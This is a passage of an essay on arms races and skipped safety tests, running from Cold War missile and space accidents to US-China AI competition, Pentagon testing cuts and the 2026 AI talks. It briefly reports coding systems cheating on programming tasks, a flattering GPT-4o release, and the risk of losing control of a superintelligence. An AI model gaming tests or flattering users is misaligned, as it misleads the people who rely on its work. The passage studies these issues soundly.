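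If the United States and China compete over AI at a steady pace for 30 years, Huntington's argument suggests that the risk of war should decline. If they compete in surges separated by lulls, each surge would be a new race in an older rivalry, and Rider and colleagues' finding would give more reason to worry about the later surges.

Enmity did not build up steadily during the Cold War, though such a buildup is one possible reason that arms races are dangerous in their later years. Jennings reports that 5 percent of Americans had a favourable opinion of the Soviet Union in 1954, 17 percent in 1967 and 34 percent in 1973. Americans' fear of war was highest in the winter of 1950–51, during the Korean War and about four years into the nuclear race. These polls fit Huntington's view that the early years are the most tense, but they cover only American opinion and end during a period of improving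 relations.

In the 2013 Oxford model, lower enmity leads to more testing, so a long contest could have made both governments more careful if their enmity had fallen in the same way. The polls don't measure what either government thought, and Jennings didn't record whether either tested its weapons more thoroughly.

### War is the wrong outcome

None of these studies counts accidents or skipped tests. Untested weapons can kill a state's own crews even during 40 years of peace, and a state can go to war with thoroughly tested ones. A long race in quality may even make war less likely and accidents more likely. If such a race reduces the chance of war, as Huntington thought, it also gives states more years to introduce new weapons, and each new weapon is another opportunity to cut corners on safety.

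The opposite is also possible, because the same fear of an imminent attack that makes war likely could lead a government to rush a weapon into service. Wars and skipped tests would then cluster in the same years, and data on war would be a rough guide to corner-cutting. A list of races and wars can't show which pattern is more common.

A newer dataset comes somewhat closer because it shows when states began using particular weapons. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025) introduced the data, which record whether each state was using each of 29 technologies, from flintlock muskets to armed drones, in each year from 1816 to 2023. The journal version, *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026), covers 31 technologies and includes ballistic missiles. A researcher could use the data to check whether states adopt new weapons sooner when a rival is arming,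 or later in a rivalry.

Even a clear answer would show only how quickly states adopted weapons. Russia adopted a new rifle in 1891 and produced two million of them within five years, but the adoption date alone doesn't show how long the army had tested the rifle beforehand. Early adoption might mean that a state skipped tests, or that it bought a finished weapon from a country that had already done them.

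The technology data also leave out warships, because landlocked countries have no use for them, but seven of Huntington's 12 completed races were naval. To measure corner-cutting, a researcher would need to know how long a government tested a weapon, how long it would have tested it without a rival, and how long it expected the rivalry to last. The data sets on arms races record none of these, so the evidence has to come from the histories of individual programmes.

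## Weapons and spacecraft fielded before they were fully tested

Histories of individual programmes sometimes show which tests a government dropped and why it was in a hurry. A few also record the schedule a programme had before its leaders demanded a faster one. The earlier schedule provides a rough baseline for corner-cutting because it suggests what the state would have done under less pressure.

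### Atlas and Thor

Atlas, the first American intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), was fielded more than five years ahead of an early schedule. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* describes a 1953 plan for an operational missile by 1965. The first three went on alert with nuclear warheads on October 31, 1959, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Day of the Atlas* (2009).

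Part of the gain came from lighter hydrogen bombs, which allowed a smaller rocket. But officials also thought the United States would be vulnerable to Soviet attack for a few years. One analyst was telling the defence community that a surprise attack could destroy up to 85 percent of American strategic bombers on the ground.

To save time, the Air Force used *concurrency*, which meant developing the Atlas missile, building it and preparing to operate it all at once. Managers made decisions before they had the test results they needed. *An Examination of Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Development Within the United States* (Bair, 2003) gives the example of launch crew training. The Air Force began writing the training courses in the autumn of 1956, but the first Atlas flight did not take place until June 1957, and it failed.

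Under concurrency, the Air Force still tested on the ground wherever it could, and it often hired two companies to develop competing versions of a major part. But the first launch sites could withstand very little blast. One control station guided several missiles and could handle only one every 15 minutes, so the missiles stood close together and a single warhead could have destroyed the group. Design changes also forced builders to tear out finished work. By April 1962 the Army's engineers had issued 2,676 changes to the Atlas construction contracts, which added 40 percent to the price.

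There is clearer evidence of a skipped test for Thor, a shorter-range missile that the Air Force developed alongside Atlas. Before flying a missile, engineers normally run a captive test, in which they fire the assembled missile while it is clamped to a stand. In *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs*, congressional auditors from what is now the GAO reported that the Air Force tried to fly Thor, "with unfavorable results", more than a year before running this test. They also concluded that the Air Force could have taken precautions to prevent one Atlas failure and one Thor failure without delaying the programme. There may have been more such cases, since the auditors complained that restrictions on their access prevented a full review.

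Atlas was soon obsolete, and the number on station fell from 32 in 1962 to 13 in 1964 as newer missiles replaced it. One of these, Minuteman, went into buried silos, and its descendants are still on alert. This fits the rule for up-front testing, since protection is worth more on a weapon that will serve for decades. But protection had also become much cheaper. A Minuteman launcher cost about $500,000, compared with $3.6 million for an Atlas silo.

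Testing could also fall short after decades of rivalry. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* found that the Air Force had flown too few Minuteman II missiles during the 1980s to support its forecast of how reliable the Minuteman III would be.

### The R-16 explosion

The Soviet R-16 missile was meant to counter Atlas. Smithsonian Magazine reports that its first launch was planned for July 1961 and that work was ahead of schedule when Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, demanded a launch by November 7, 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

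RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* describes what followed. The launch team fuelled the missile on October 23. Safety rules required everyone but essential staff to leave, yet about 150 people stayed, including Nedelin. An electrical fault then burst the wrong set of membranes in the fuel lines, after which the missile could stand fuelled for no more than two days. The team had no procedure for draining it. When some officers proposed draining it anyway, Nedelin reportedly shouted that there would be no time for that in a nuclear war.

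The next day, technicians ran several checks at once to save time. After one of them, somebody left a switch in the wrong position. The switch controlled the order of the missile's operations, and by the time others noticed, the missile's batteries were already on. Resetting the switch opened a valve and started the second-stage engine, which burned through the fuel tank below it. About 250 people were around the missile, and at least 92 died, including Nedelin.

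Investigators found a design flaw in the control system that earlier tests had missed. They also found that the fire wouldn't have happened if the team had reset the switch before turning on the power. They blamed overconfidence and recommended more tests and better safety measures, but they wanted launches to resume within weeks. The next attempt came in February 1961, still five months ahead of the original schedule. In October 1963 another missile accident killed people at the same launch site.

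The Soviet Union had only a handful of ICBMs, and it wanted the R-16 quickly because it feared falling behind. That fear doesn't explain the November 7 deadline for a test launch. One test launch eight months early would have done little for Soviet security, and the date seems to have been chosen to please Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader.

### Two spacecraft in 1967

In 1961 President Kennedy publicly committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The United States and the Soviet Union were still racing to get there in 1967, when each lost a crew within three months of the other.

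On January 27, 1967, a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. Their cabin was full of pure oxygen, in which ordinary materials burn fiercely. But the rocket carried no fuel, and nobody had classified the rehearsal as hazardous. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, explains that the usual precautions for a dangerous test therefore didn't apply. No fire or medical teams were standing by, and rescuers needed about five minutes to open the hatches. A congressional committee, whose report NASA has published, found no adequate explanation for the failure to recognize the hazard. Officials told the committee they thought they had removed everything that could start a fire.

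The space race may have contributed to the Apollo 1 fire. When the spacecraft reached NASA, its builder still had 113 significant engineering changes to make. But NASA had used pure oxygen on the launch pad throughout its two earlier crewed programmes without a fire, and that success may have led NASA to underestimate the danger as much as the schedule did.

After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA classified every test in pure oxygen as hazardous. According to Apollo Explorer, a manager ordered within days that only the director of the Houston space centre could let tests with concentrated oxygen continue for reasons of schedule. Engineers added nitrogen to the cabin air on the pad and designed a hatch that opened in seconds. Astronauts didn't fly again for 20 months, but the United States still met Kennedy's deadline for landing on the Moon.

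NASA took another large risk in December 1968, when it sent three astronauts around the Moon on the first Saturn V rocket to carry a crew, although two engines had shut down early on the rocket's previous flight. It did so mainly because the lunar lander was late, but it also feared that a Soviet crew would get there first.

Soyuz 1 is the best-documented case of a skipped test. By early 1967 Soviet engineers had tried three times to fly the new spacecraft without a crew. According to The Space Review's *Fifty years later*, the first spacecraft was lost during re-entry, the second attempt ended in an explosion that destroyed the launch pad, and the third spacecraft came back with a hole in its heat shield. NASA's history of the Soviet programme reports that engineers had also found 2,123 defects in the first flight model and that two of seven parachute drops had failed.

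The Soviets normally flew a crew only after a fully successful automated flight. In March 1967 most of the designers nevertheless recommended putting a cosmonaut on the next flight. They had some grounds, because many of the faults were in systems a person on board could have operated by hand. On April 24 the main parachute jammed in its container and the reserve tangled with a smaller parachute that hadn't detached. The cosmonaut, Vladimir Komarov, died when the capsule hit the ground at 144 kilometres an hour.

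The official inquiry concluded that air pressure from the cabin had squeezed the container around the parachute. None of the three earlier spacecraft could have revealed this fault. One blew up before re-entry, one never left the ground, and a hole in the third let the pressure equalise. Another automated flight would probably have exposed the fault if the capsule had come down intact. However, at least four drop tests had missed it, and even the officials who opposed the launch were worried about other parts.

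It is hard to blame the race alone, because after the Apollo fire no American crew was likely to fly for many months, and Soviet planners had time for another test. In March the head of cosmonaut training, Nikolai Kamanin, had said publicly that haste caused the American deaths and that his own country was in no such hurry. Perhaps Soviet leaders saw the American pause as a chance to catch up, since they had flown nobody for two years while NASA flew ten crews. But they also wanted a success for May Day and for the revolution's fiftieth anniversary. Komarov himself also pushed for a crewed flight, according to notes by the chief designer cited in Smithsonian Magazine.

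Engineers redesigned the container and added a separate system to release the smaller parachute. The next Soyuz crew flew 18 months after the accident.

### A missile defence for a distant threat

The United States skipped tests again in 2004, when it had no public goal to reach first and no superpower rival. In 1998 a commission led by Donald Rumsfeld had warned that North Korea or Iran could build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so. The threat had no end date, and it wasn't clear when it would begin.

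In January 2002 Rumsfeld, by then secretary of defense, exempted the Missile Defense Agency from most of the Pentagon's usual rules for buying and testing weapons. That December an interceptor failed a flight test because the part meant to hit the target didn't separate from its rocket. Six days later President George W. Bush announced that the system would be in place by 2004. The agency put its first interceptor into a silo in Alaska in July 2004, and the next two tests failed because the interceptors didn't leave the ground. The version in the silos didn't hit a target until September 2006.

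North Korea first tested an ICBM in 2017, so the agency would have had time for those tests before it deployed anything. The administration argued that some defence was better than none and that engineers could improve the system once it was in place. That argument is reasonable if the threat might appear without warning, but it is a much weaker reason to keep building before testing, which the agency did again. From about 2008 it installed interceptors with a new version of the part that hits the target, before that version had hit a target. The new version failed both its tests in 2010 and did not succeed until 2014. By 2012 the auditors' estimate of the cost of proving and fixing it had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion.

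Nobody died, because an interceptor that misses a practice target only wastes money. The danger was that a president might rely on it in a crisis. The case counts against the idea that a long time horizon makes a state patient, because a threat that might last for decades but could start at any moment created much the same hurry as a short race.

### Locks on nuclear weapons and the end of airborne alert

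The Cold War also produced improvements in safety. By 1960 the United States had nuclear weapons at bases across Europe, some of them on allied aircraft guarded by very few Americans. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the weapons in Europe. These electronic or mechanical locks prevent a weapon from detonating unless its user has a code.

The order for the locks came during one of the tensest years of the Cold War. It was possible even then because the locks reduced one danger without giving the Soviet Union an advantage. In December 1962 a Pentagon official described them in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy them. Commanders who feared that the codes might not arrive in a war were slower to accept the locks, and the Navy kept them off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War.

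Protection against accidental detonation also spread slowly. In 1968 the Pentagon adopted a standard requiring that a weapon in an accident have less than a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion. In 1990 a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell reported that only a little over half of the stockpile had the modern electrical safety system designed to meet that standard. The long contest gave engineers time to invent safer weapons, but the government kept older ones in service for decades because they still worked.

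*Airborne alert* ended more quickly. From around 1960 the Air Force kept some bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board, so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy all its bombers on the ground. The committee that warned Eisenhower about that danger in 1957 had recommended the flights. In January 1966 one of the bombers collided with a refuelling plane over Palomares, Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its four hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara wanted to end the flights, but the military objected and he settled for reducing them.

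In January 1968 another bomber caught fire and crashed near Thule in Greenland, with much the same result, and the armed flights stopped almost at once. The crash embarrassed Denmark, which governed Greenland and banned nuclear weapons from its territory. The United States had also become much less dependent on bombers since 1960. It now had more than 1,000 missiles on land and over 600 on submarines, so it gave up very little by stopping the flights. The competition had lasted long enough to make a dangerous practice unnecessary, although it took two accidents to persuade the military of this.

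### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet biological weapons programme lasted even longer, but there is little sign that it became safer. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972 and soon afterwards secretly expanded its programme. It built a network of institutes that could work for decades, which suggests its leaders expected a long contest.

On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1994 the biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues showed that nearly all the victims whose movements they could trace had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant that day. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers had removed a clogged air filter and the next shift had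 started production without replacing it. His account is plausible but second-hand.

If he was right, the precaution wasn't skipped to meet a deadline, since replacing a filter takes very little time. Secrecy mattered more, because officials couldn't admit what had happened without admitting that they had broken the treaty. Doctors therefore treated patients without knowing the source. The programme moved anthrax production to a larger plant in Kazakhstan and developed a more potent strain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

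### Comparing the cases

| Case | What leaders expected | Precaution they skipped or risk they took | Result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas and Thor, 1950s | A few years of exposure to attack | Deciding before test results; flying Thor before captive tests | Avoidable failures and expensive rebuilding | Better-protected missiles replaced them |
| R-16, 1960 | A dangerous Soviet lag, and a holiday deadline | Keeping people beside a faulty, fuelled missile | At least 92 deaths | More tests, but launches within months |
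| Apollo 1, 1967 | A race with a public finish line | No fire precautions in pure oxygen | 3 deaths | New hatch, cabin air and rules |
| Soyuz 1, 1967 | The same race, plus two anniversaries | No successful automated flight first | 1 death | New parachute container |
| US missile defence, 2004 | A threat with no clear start or end | Installing interceptors before they had hit a target | Failed tests and expensive repairs | Repairs, then another untested version |
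| Nuclear locks, from 1962 | Weapons abroad for many years | Few guards on some weapons | No known unauthorised use | Locks on most weapons, though not on submarine missiles |
| Airborne alert, to 1968 | A possible surprise attack at any time | Routine flights with live bombs | Plutonium in Spain and Greenland | Armed flights ended |
| Soviet biological weapons, from the 1970s | A long, secret contest | A missing air filter, by one account | At least 66 deaths | A larger plant elsewhere |

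States hurried in every case with a short window or a finish line, which fits the models in which a near prize makes states less careful. But they weren't always careful when the horizon was long. The missile defence programme was as rushed as Atlas, and the biological weapons programme was run carelessly even though it wasn't rushed.

### Other reasons for the haste

New technology fails more often at first, whoever builds it and however long they expect to compete. The first two test flights of the Atlas missile failed, but over its whole history, including its later use as a space rocket, 477 of 576 launches succeeded. So part of what looks like growing care during the Cold War is engineers getting better at building rockets. Inexperience is a weaker explanation for people's decisions, and it doesn't explain why 250 people were standing around a fuelled missile or why a cosmonaut boarded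 a spacecraft that had failed three times.

Organisations also hurry without a rival. In January 1986, long after the Moon race, NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather over the objections of engineers who feared that its rubber seals would fail. Seven people died. NASA had promised a busy flight schedule and was struggling to keep to it. In the R-16 and Soyuz cases, the most important dates were Soviet holidays. Rivalry probably made those dates more important, since leaders wanted to celebrate by beating the Americans, but the holidays would have existed anyway.

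Secrecy may make safety seem to have improved more than it did, because governments have had less time to release files on more recent accidents. The Soviet government hid the truth about the R-16 until 1989, and many documents on the accidents of the 1960s became public only after the country collapsed.

Secrecy can also keep rivals from learning from each other's accidents. In March 1961, six years before the Apollo 1 fire, the Soviet trainee cosmonaut Valentin Bondarenko died in a fire in an oxygen-rich chamber. The Soviet government concealed the accident until 1986. News of it might have alarmed NASA, though NASA also had a warning from fires in American oxygen chambers in 1962.

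The hardest problem to fix is the choice of cases, which show how corner-cutting happens better than they show how often. Historians study the R-16 and Soyuz 1 because people died, and write little about hurried programmes that went well. If four in five new missile and space programmes of that period were hurried, about four in five of the accidents would come from hurried programmes even if haste did no harm. To show that short windows cause skipped tests, a researcher would have to include the hurried programmes that tested fully and the unhurried ones that didn't.

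### Do organisations learn from near-accidents?

A long contest gives a state many chances to learn from its mistakes and become safer. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that organisations often fail to learn from theirs. He built on *Normal Accidents* (1984) by the sociologist Charles Perrow, which argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems that are complicated and leave little time to correct an error.

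Sagan found many near-accidents in American records on nuclear weapons that the military had misread, hidden or forgotten. In one case, during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, the Air Force put nuclear warheads on most of the test missiles at a base in California. It then launched another missile, an Atlas, from the same base because the test was already scheduled. Apparently nobody considered that the Soviet Union might know about the warheads and mistake the launch for an attack.

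He also showed that a safety measure can create a new danger. The bomber that crashed near Thule had been watching an early-warning radar station so that commanders could tell a broken communications link from a Soviet attack. If one of its bombs had produced a nuclear explosion near the station, the radar would have gone silent and the accident would have looked like a Soviet attack.

Sagan thinks the causes are mostly political. People who report a near-accident risk being blamed for it, and their superiors can always describe it as proof that the safeguards worked. The Soyuz inquiry fits this view well. The Space Review recounts that some engineers privately believed factory workers had baked the capsule's heat protection without covering the parachute containers, which left the containers rough and sticky inside. The official report blamed air pressure instead. The chief parachute designer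 lost his job, although the unofficial explanation cleared his institute.

Researchers on "high-reliability organisations", including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, take the other side of the debate. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where dangerous work goes on every day with surprisingly few accidents. They credited constant training, leaders who put safety first, and the authority of staff at any rank to stop an operation. The US Navy cut its rate of serious aircraft accidents per flight hour by more than 90 percent between the 1950s and the 1990s, right through the Cold War. In 1994 La Porte replied to Sagan that he and his colleagues had never claimed most organisations could work this safely, only that a few did.

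No American nuclear weapon has ever caused an accidental nuclear explosion. That record rules out a very high hazard, but it doesn't show whether the weapons were well managed or the country was moderately lucky. If the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had been 2 percent a year, there would still have been a 40 percent chance of getting through 45 years without one. At 6.5 percent a year, that chance would have fallen to about 5 percent.

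The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they studied different kinds of work. A carrier crew launches and lands aircraft thousands of times a year, so mistakes are frequent and their causes are usually easy to find. Nuclear commanders see very few serious failures, and most of those are secret. An untested weapon that a state rarely uses is much more like the nuclear case, and the state may learn very little about how it fails even after owning it for decades.

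Outsiders with power also seem to help. Apollo 1 led to a published inquiry and public hearings in Congress, and NASA extensively redesigned the spacecraft. There was no independent inquiry into Sverdlovsk until the Soviet government had fallen. But organisations can still forget what they have learned. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that in the years before the Challenger disaster, NASA's managers had come to treat damage to the shuttle's seals as normal because each damaged shuttle had returned safely. After seven more people died on the shuttle Columbia in 2003, investigators found that managers had come to treat falling foam the same way.

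## What the United States and China expect and how they test

Most of the governments in those histories kept their plans secret, so historians had to piece together what leaders expected. The United States and China are much more open about how long they expect to compete over AI. The United States also publishes figures on the staff who check its weapons tests.

### What each government expects

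American documents describe both a sprint and a long competition. The White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. Arbel and Tokson quote a line from it that compares the contest to the space race, which had a finish line on the Moon. But the plan opens by describing victory as having the largest AI ecosystem, which lets a country set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits. This kind of lead is closer to market share, which countries can keep gaining or losing for decades.

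The Department of War leans towards expecting a long competition. In its January 2026 strategy, it expects AI to redefine military affairs "over the next decade" and wants systems whose parts can be replaced as fast as companies release better ones. Replaceable parts would be less useful to a military that expected a single system to be decisive.

Others in Washington have argued for building AGI as fast as possible, and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to do it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) thought such proposals hadn't yet changed policy much, and that most American politicians simply wanted to stay ahead of China in technology generally.

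China's published plans set goals many years ahead. The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) set goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030, with China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council's August 2025 guidelines for the "AI Plus" initiative set targets for using AI, not for building one decisive system first. They call for new smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, with a further stage by 2035.

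The Chinese military plans even further ahead. The 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, sets the goals of completing the military's modernisation by 2035 and making it world-class by mid-century. It also warns of "technology surprise" and a widening gap with the leading militaries. So a government can plan for decades and still fear a sudden loss, and that fear could affect its decision about whether to finish a test more than the plan does. Either government could also be running a secret programme that doesn't match its published plans.

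### The argument over a finish line

Arbel and Tokson argue that a country could win the AI race for good only by using its lead to disable its rival permanently, whether by conquest, by destroying its ability to do AI research or by threatening to annihilate it. Otherwise the rival would catch up, because knowledge about AI spreads. Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has said that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers and train their own models on them.

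Recent measurements of the gap are consistent with this. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that on December 3 the best downloadable Chinese model was about three months behind the best closed American models. He compared only publicly available models, so the gap between the two countries' unreleased systems could be larger or smaller.

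A three-month lead is about as long as the 90-day test in the Pentagon example at the start. Unless a finish line is close, an American developer that stopped for such a test might lose less than three months of its lead, because competitors that learn from its releases would have less to copy during the test.

Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because these depend on factories and skills that are hard to copy. They also accept that AI able to improve itself could in principle produce a lasting lead, but they doubt it would, since improvements usually get harder to find and progress would run into limits on chips and electricity.

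That reply is stronger against the claim that a lead would be permanent than against the claim that it would be brief but overwhelming. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligence to give its owner complete dominance over countries without it. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". If either is right, a lead of a few months could be enough, provided the leader used it before others caught up.

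In an essay for the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon doubts that any lead in AI would be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. He argues that an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons at once, using a plan it could never test in real conditions. The rival could hide its weapons, build decoys or disconnect its systems from networks. This is a strong objection to the idea that either the United States or China could win the competition outright. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expects a system to be decisive may still rush to build it.

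### If there is a finish line, should a state race?

Katzke and Futerman reply to the case for racing by accepting its main assumption, that superintelligence would defeat a superpower's military. If so, a rival that expected this would have reason to attack the data centres before the project was finished. Losing control of the system would also threaten the state that built it, since the system could defeat that state's military too. And whoever controlled the system within that state would have enough power to end democracy.

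They also argue that a decisive advantage is plausible only if capability rises extremely fast, because other countries could keep up with gradual progress. They think losing control is also most likely when progress is very fast. If they are right, states most need tests when a decisive advantage is plausible, but believing they could gain that advantage also makes them most reluctant to stop for tests.

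They conclude that the contest is a *trust dilemma*, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing and will race only if it expects its rival to. Some invented payoffs show how this differs from the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state gets 4 if both hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. The remaining payoff, for racing alone, decides how much trust restraint requires:

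| Payoff from racing alone | When holding back is better |
|---|---|
| 3 | if the rival is more than 50% likely to hold back |
| 3.8 | if the rival is more than 83% likely to hold back |
| 5 | never |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, so Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on racing alone being worth less than mutual restraint. They take no position on how likely a loss of control is. A government that thought it very unlikely, and expected no attack from its rival, could conclude that the last row describes its situation. Katzke and Futerman make a stronger case that advocates of a race have to defend that belief than that the belief is wrong.

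They are also optimistic about checking compliance. They expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI, and inspections have worked in the past when such distinctions were easy to make. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the 2025 collection, think AI in general is hard to inspect because its civilian and military uses often look identical, so inspectors would have to see a state's military and economic secrets. Both views could be right if a superintelligence project would be unusually large and separate, but it might run in the same data centres as ordinary commercial AI.

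### A slow approach or a fast one

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether a long approach to AGI would be safer. Kreps compares the danger to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She thinks AGI could eventually reduce such misunderstandings by helping leaders predict how others would react.

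Her argument depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress, for example through published evaluations or the amount of computing power in use. She favours faster development, but she also wants militaries to start testing AI systems early and agree on what to do about known failures, much as air forces keep maintenance records.

Brundage doubts that developers moving at that speed would take the time. If companies were testing for shorter periods because they had become better at it, he would expect them to catch more problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and widely used coding systems cheated on programming tasks. He also worries about a "flash war", in which two countries' automated systems escalate a conflict before people understand what is happening.

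Brundage has the better evidence on testing, although we can't tell from a few well-known failures whether failures have become more common. Kreps's point about secrecy still matters, because a government that can't see how its rival tests may assume the worst. The collection's editors think the disagreement depends partly on whether competition makes countries more secretive. There has recently been less for a rival to see at the Pentagon.

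### Faster adoption and fewer testers at the Pentagon

The January 2026 strategy includes measures to speed up military AI. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. He told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war, and he gave seven leading projects six months to show a first version to users. One project is to develop AI agents for uses that range from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

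Hegseth also ordered officials to measure how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The public part of the strategy doesn't require a count of accidents or failed tests. Project leaders will know their superiors are ranking them on speed and impact, so they have little to gain from longer testing unless a failure would show up in the figures. However, the board can't waive tests that Congress requires by law.

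Some of those tests have had fewer overseers since May 2025. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation independently checks whether the armed forces test major weapons properly under realistic conditions. Congress created it in 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff from 94 to 46, arguing that its unnecessary functions were slowing the deployment of weapons. He also ended its contracts for outside staff, who numbered between 100 and 200 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics*.

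The office has since regained some of its civilian posts, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. But the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 3.0 before the cuts to 3.8 in January 2026. These figures don't account for the contractors the office lost.

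Members of Congress who oppose the cuts quoted more of GAO's findings in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Some of the remaining staff had to cover types of weapons they didn't know well, and for about two months they couldn't get into the main store of test data. GAO concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". It was also concerned that the armed forces might be using a fast-track route for new weapons to avoid required tests. The office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route. According to the letter, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July.

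This is good evidence that the Pentagon reduced its ability to find faults, but much weaker evidence that it did so because of China. Hegseth also wanted to save about $300 million a year, and the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body, took part in the review behind the cuts. The office covers ordinary weapons as well as those that use AI, and staff numbers can't show whether any particular system was tested for less time.

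The cuts are even weaker evidence about the effect of the contest's expected length. They came seven months before the strategy that described a race for the foreseeable future, and the United States had been competing with China for years while the office was at full strength. Expected length could explain the cuts only if officials had changed their minds about how long the contest would last, and neither the order nor the strategy describes such a change.

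### What China requires

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a company to pass a security assessment before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions. It must test the service on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.

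Many of these questions check for political content that the government forbids. A model could pass and still be unreliable in a power grid or a weapon. The rules also don't apply to systems that a company or institute develops but doesn't offer to the public, so they provide little information about the systems that matter most in a contest between states.

In a 2021 position paper for United Nations talks on weapons, China called on countries to strengthen safety evaluation of military AI and make sure people can stop a weapon at any time. The paper was a diplomatic statement and may partly have been an attempt to restrain the United States. It doesn't show how long the Chinese military tests anything, and China has no public auditor like GAO to report on this.

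Both governments have published plans for a long competition, yet China added testing requirements for public AI services while the Pentagon was trying to remove obstacles to military AI. This comparison can't show how a long contest affects testing, because China's rules are about controlling what citizens read and the Pentagon's are about equipping soldiers. Each government might also have made the same choice if it had expected the contest to end in five years.

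### The talks of 2026

The two governments still discussed AI at several meetings in 2026. The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026) describes preparatory talks in New York on September 20. Xi Jinping and President Trump agreed later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington, to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents.

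The two governments described the agreement in nearly the same words. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, and the main difference is that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

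US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release. This is the part of the talks most relevant to cutting safety corners. Better methods could make tests quicker or help them find more faults, and a state gives up little by sharing them. But sharing a method doesn't oblige either side to use it. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

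In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement, which covered only control of nuclear weapons. Bessent thought competition wouldn't affect the new agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

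Bessent may be right if the agreement hampers both militaries very little, as the locks on nuclear weapons did in the 1960s. It would hamper them more in a war between automated systems, where waiting for a person could mean losing. Human involvement also can't replace testing, because an officer who approves a strike on the advice of an untested system may have no way to tell that the advice is wrong.

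The incident channel depends on each side reporting its own failures, and a government embarrassed by an accident could stay silent, as the Soviet Union did about Sverdlovsk. Two days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The channel also can't show whether a rival has stopped developing more powerful systems, which a state would need to know before stopping too. Still, the United States and China have agreed on a channel before any AI crisis comparable to the Cuban missile crisis, while Washington and Moscow set up their hotline only after it.

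### What it costs to stay in
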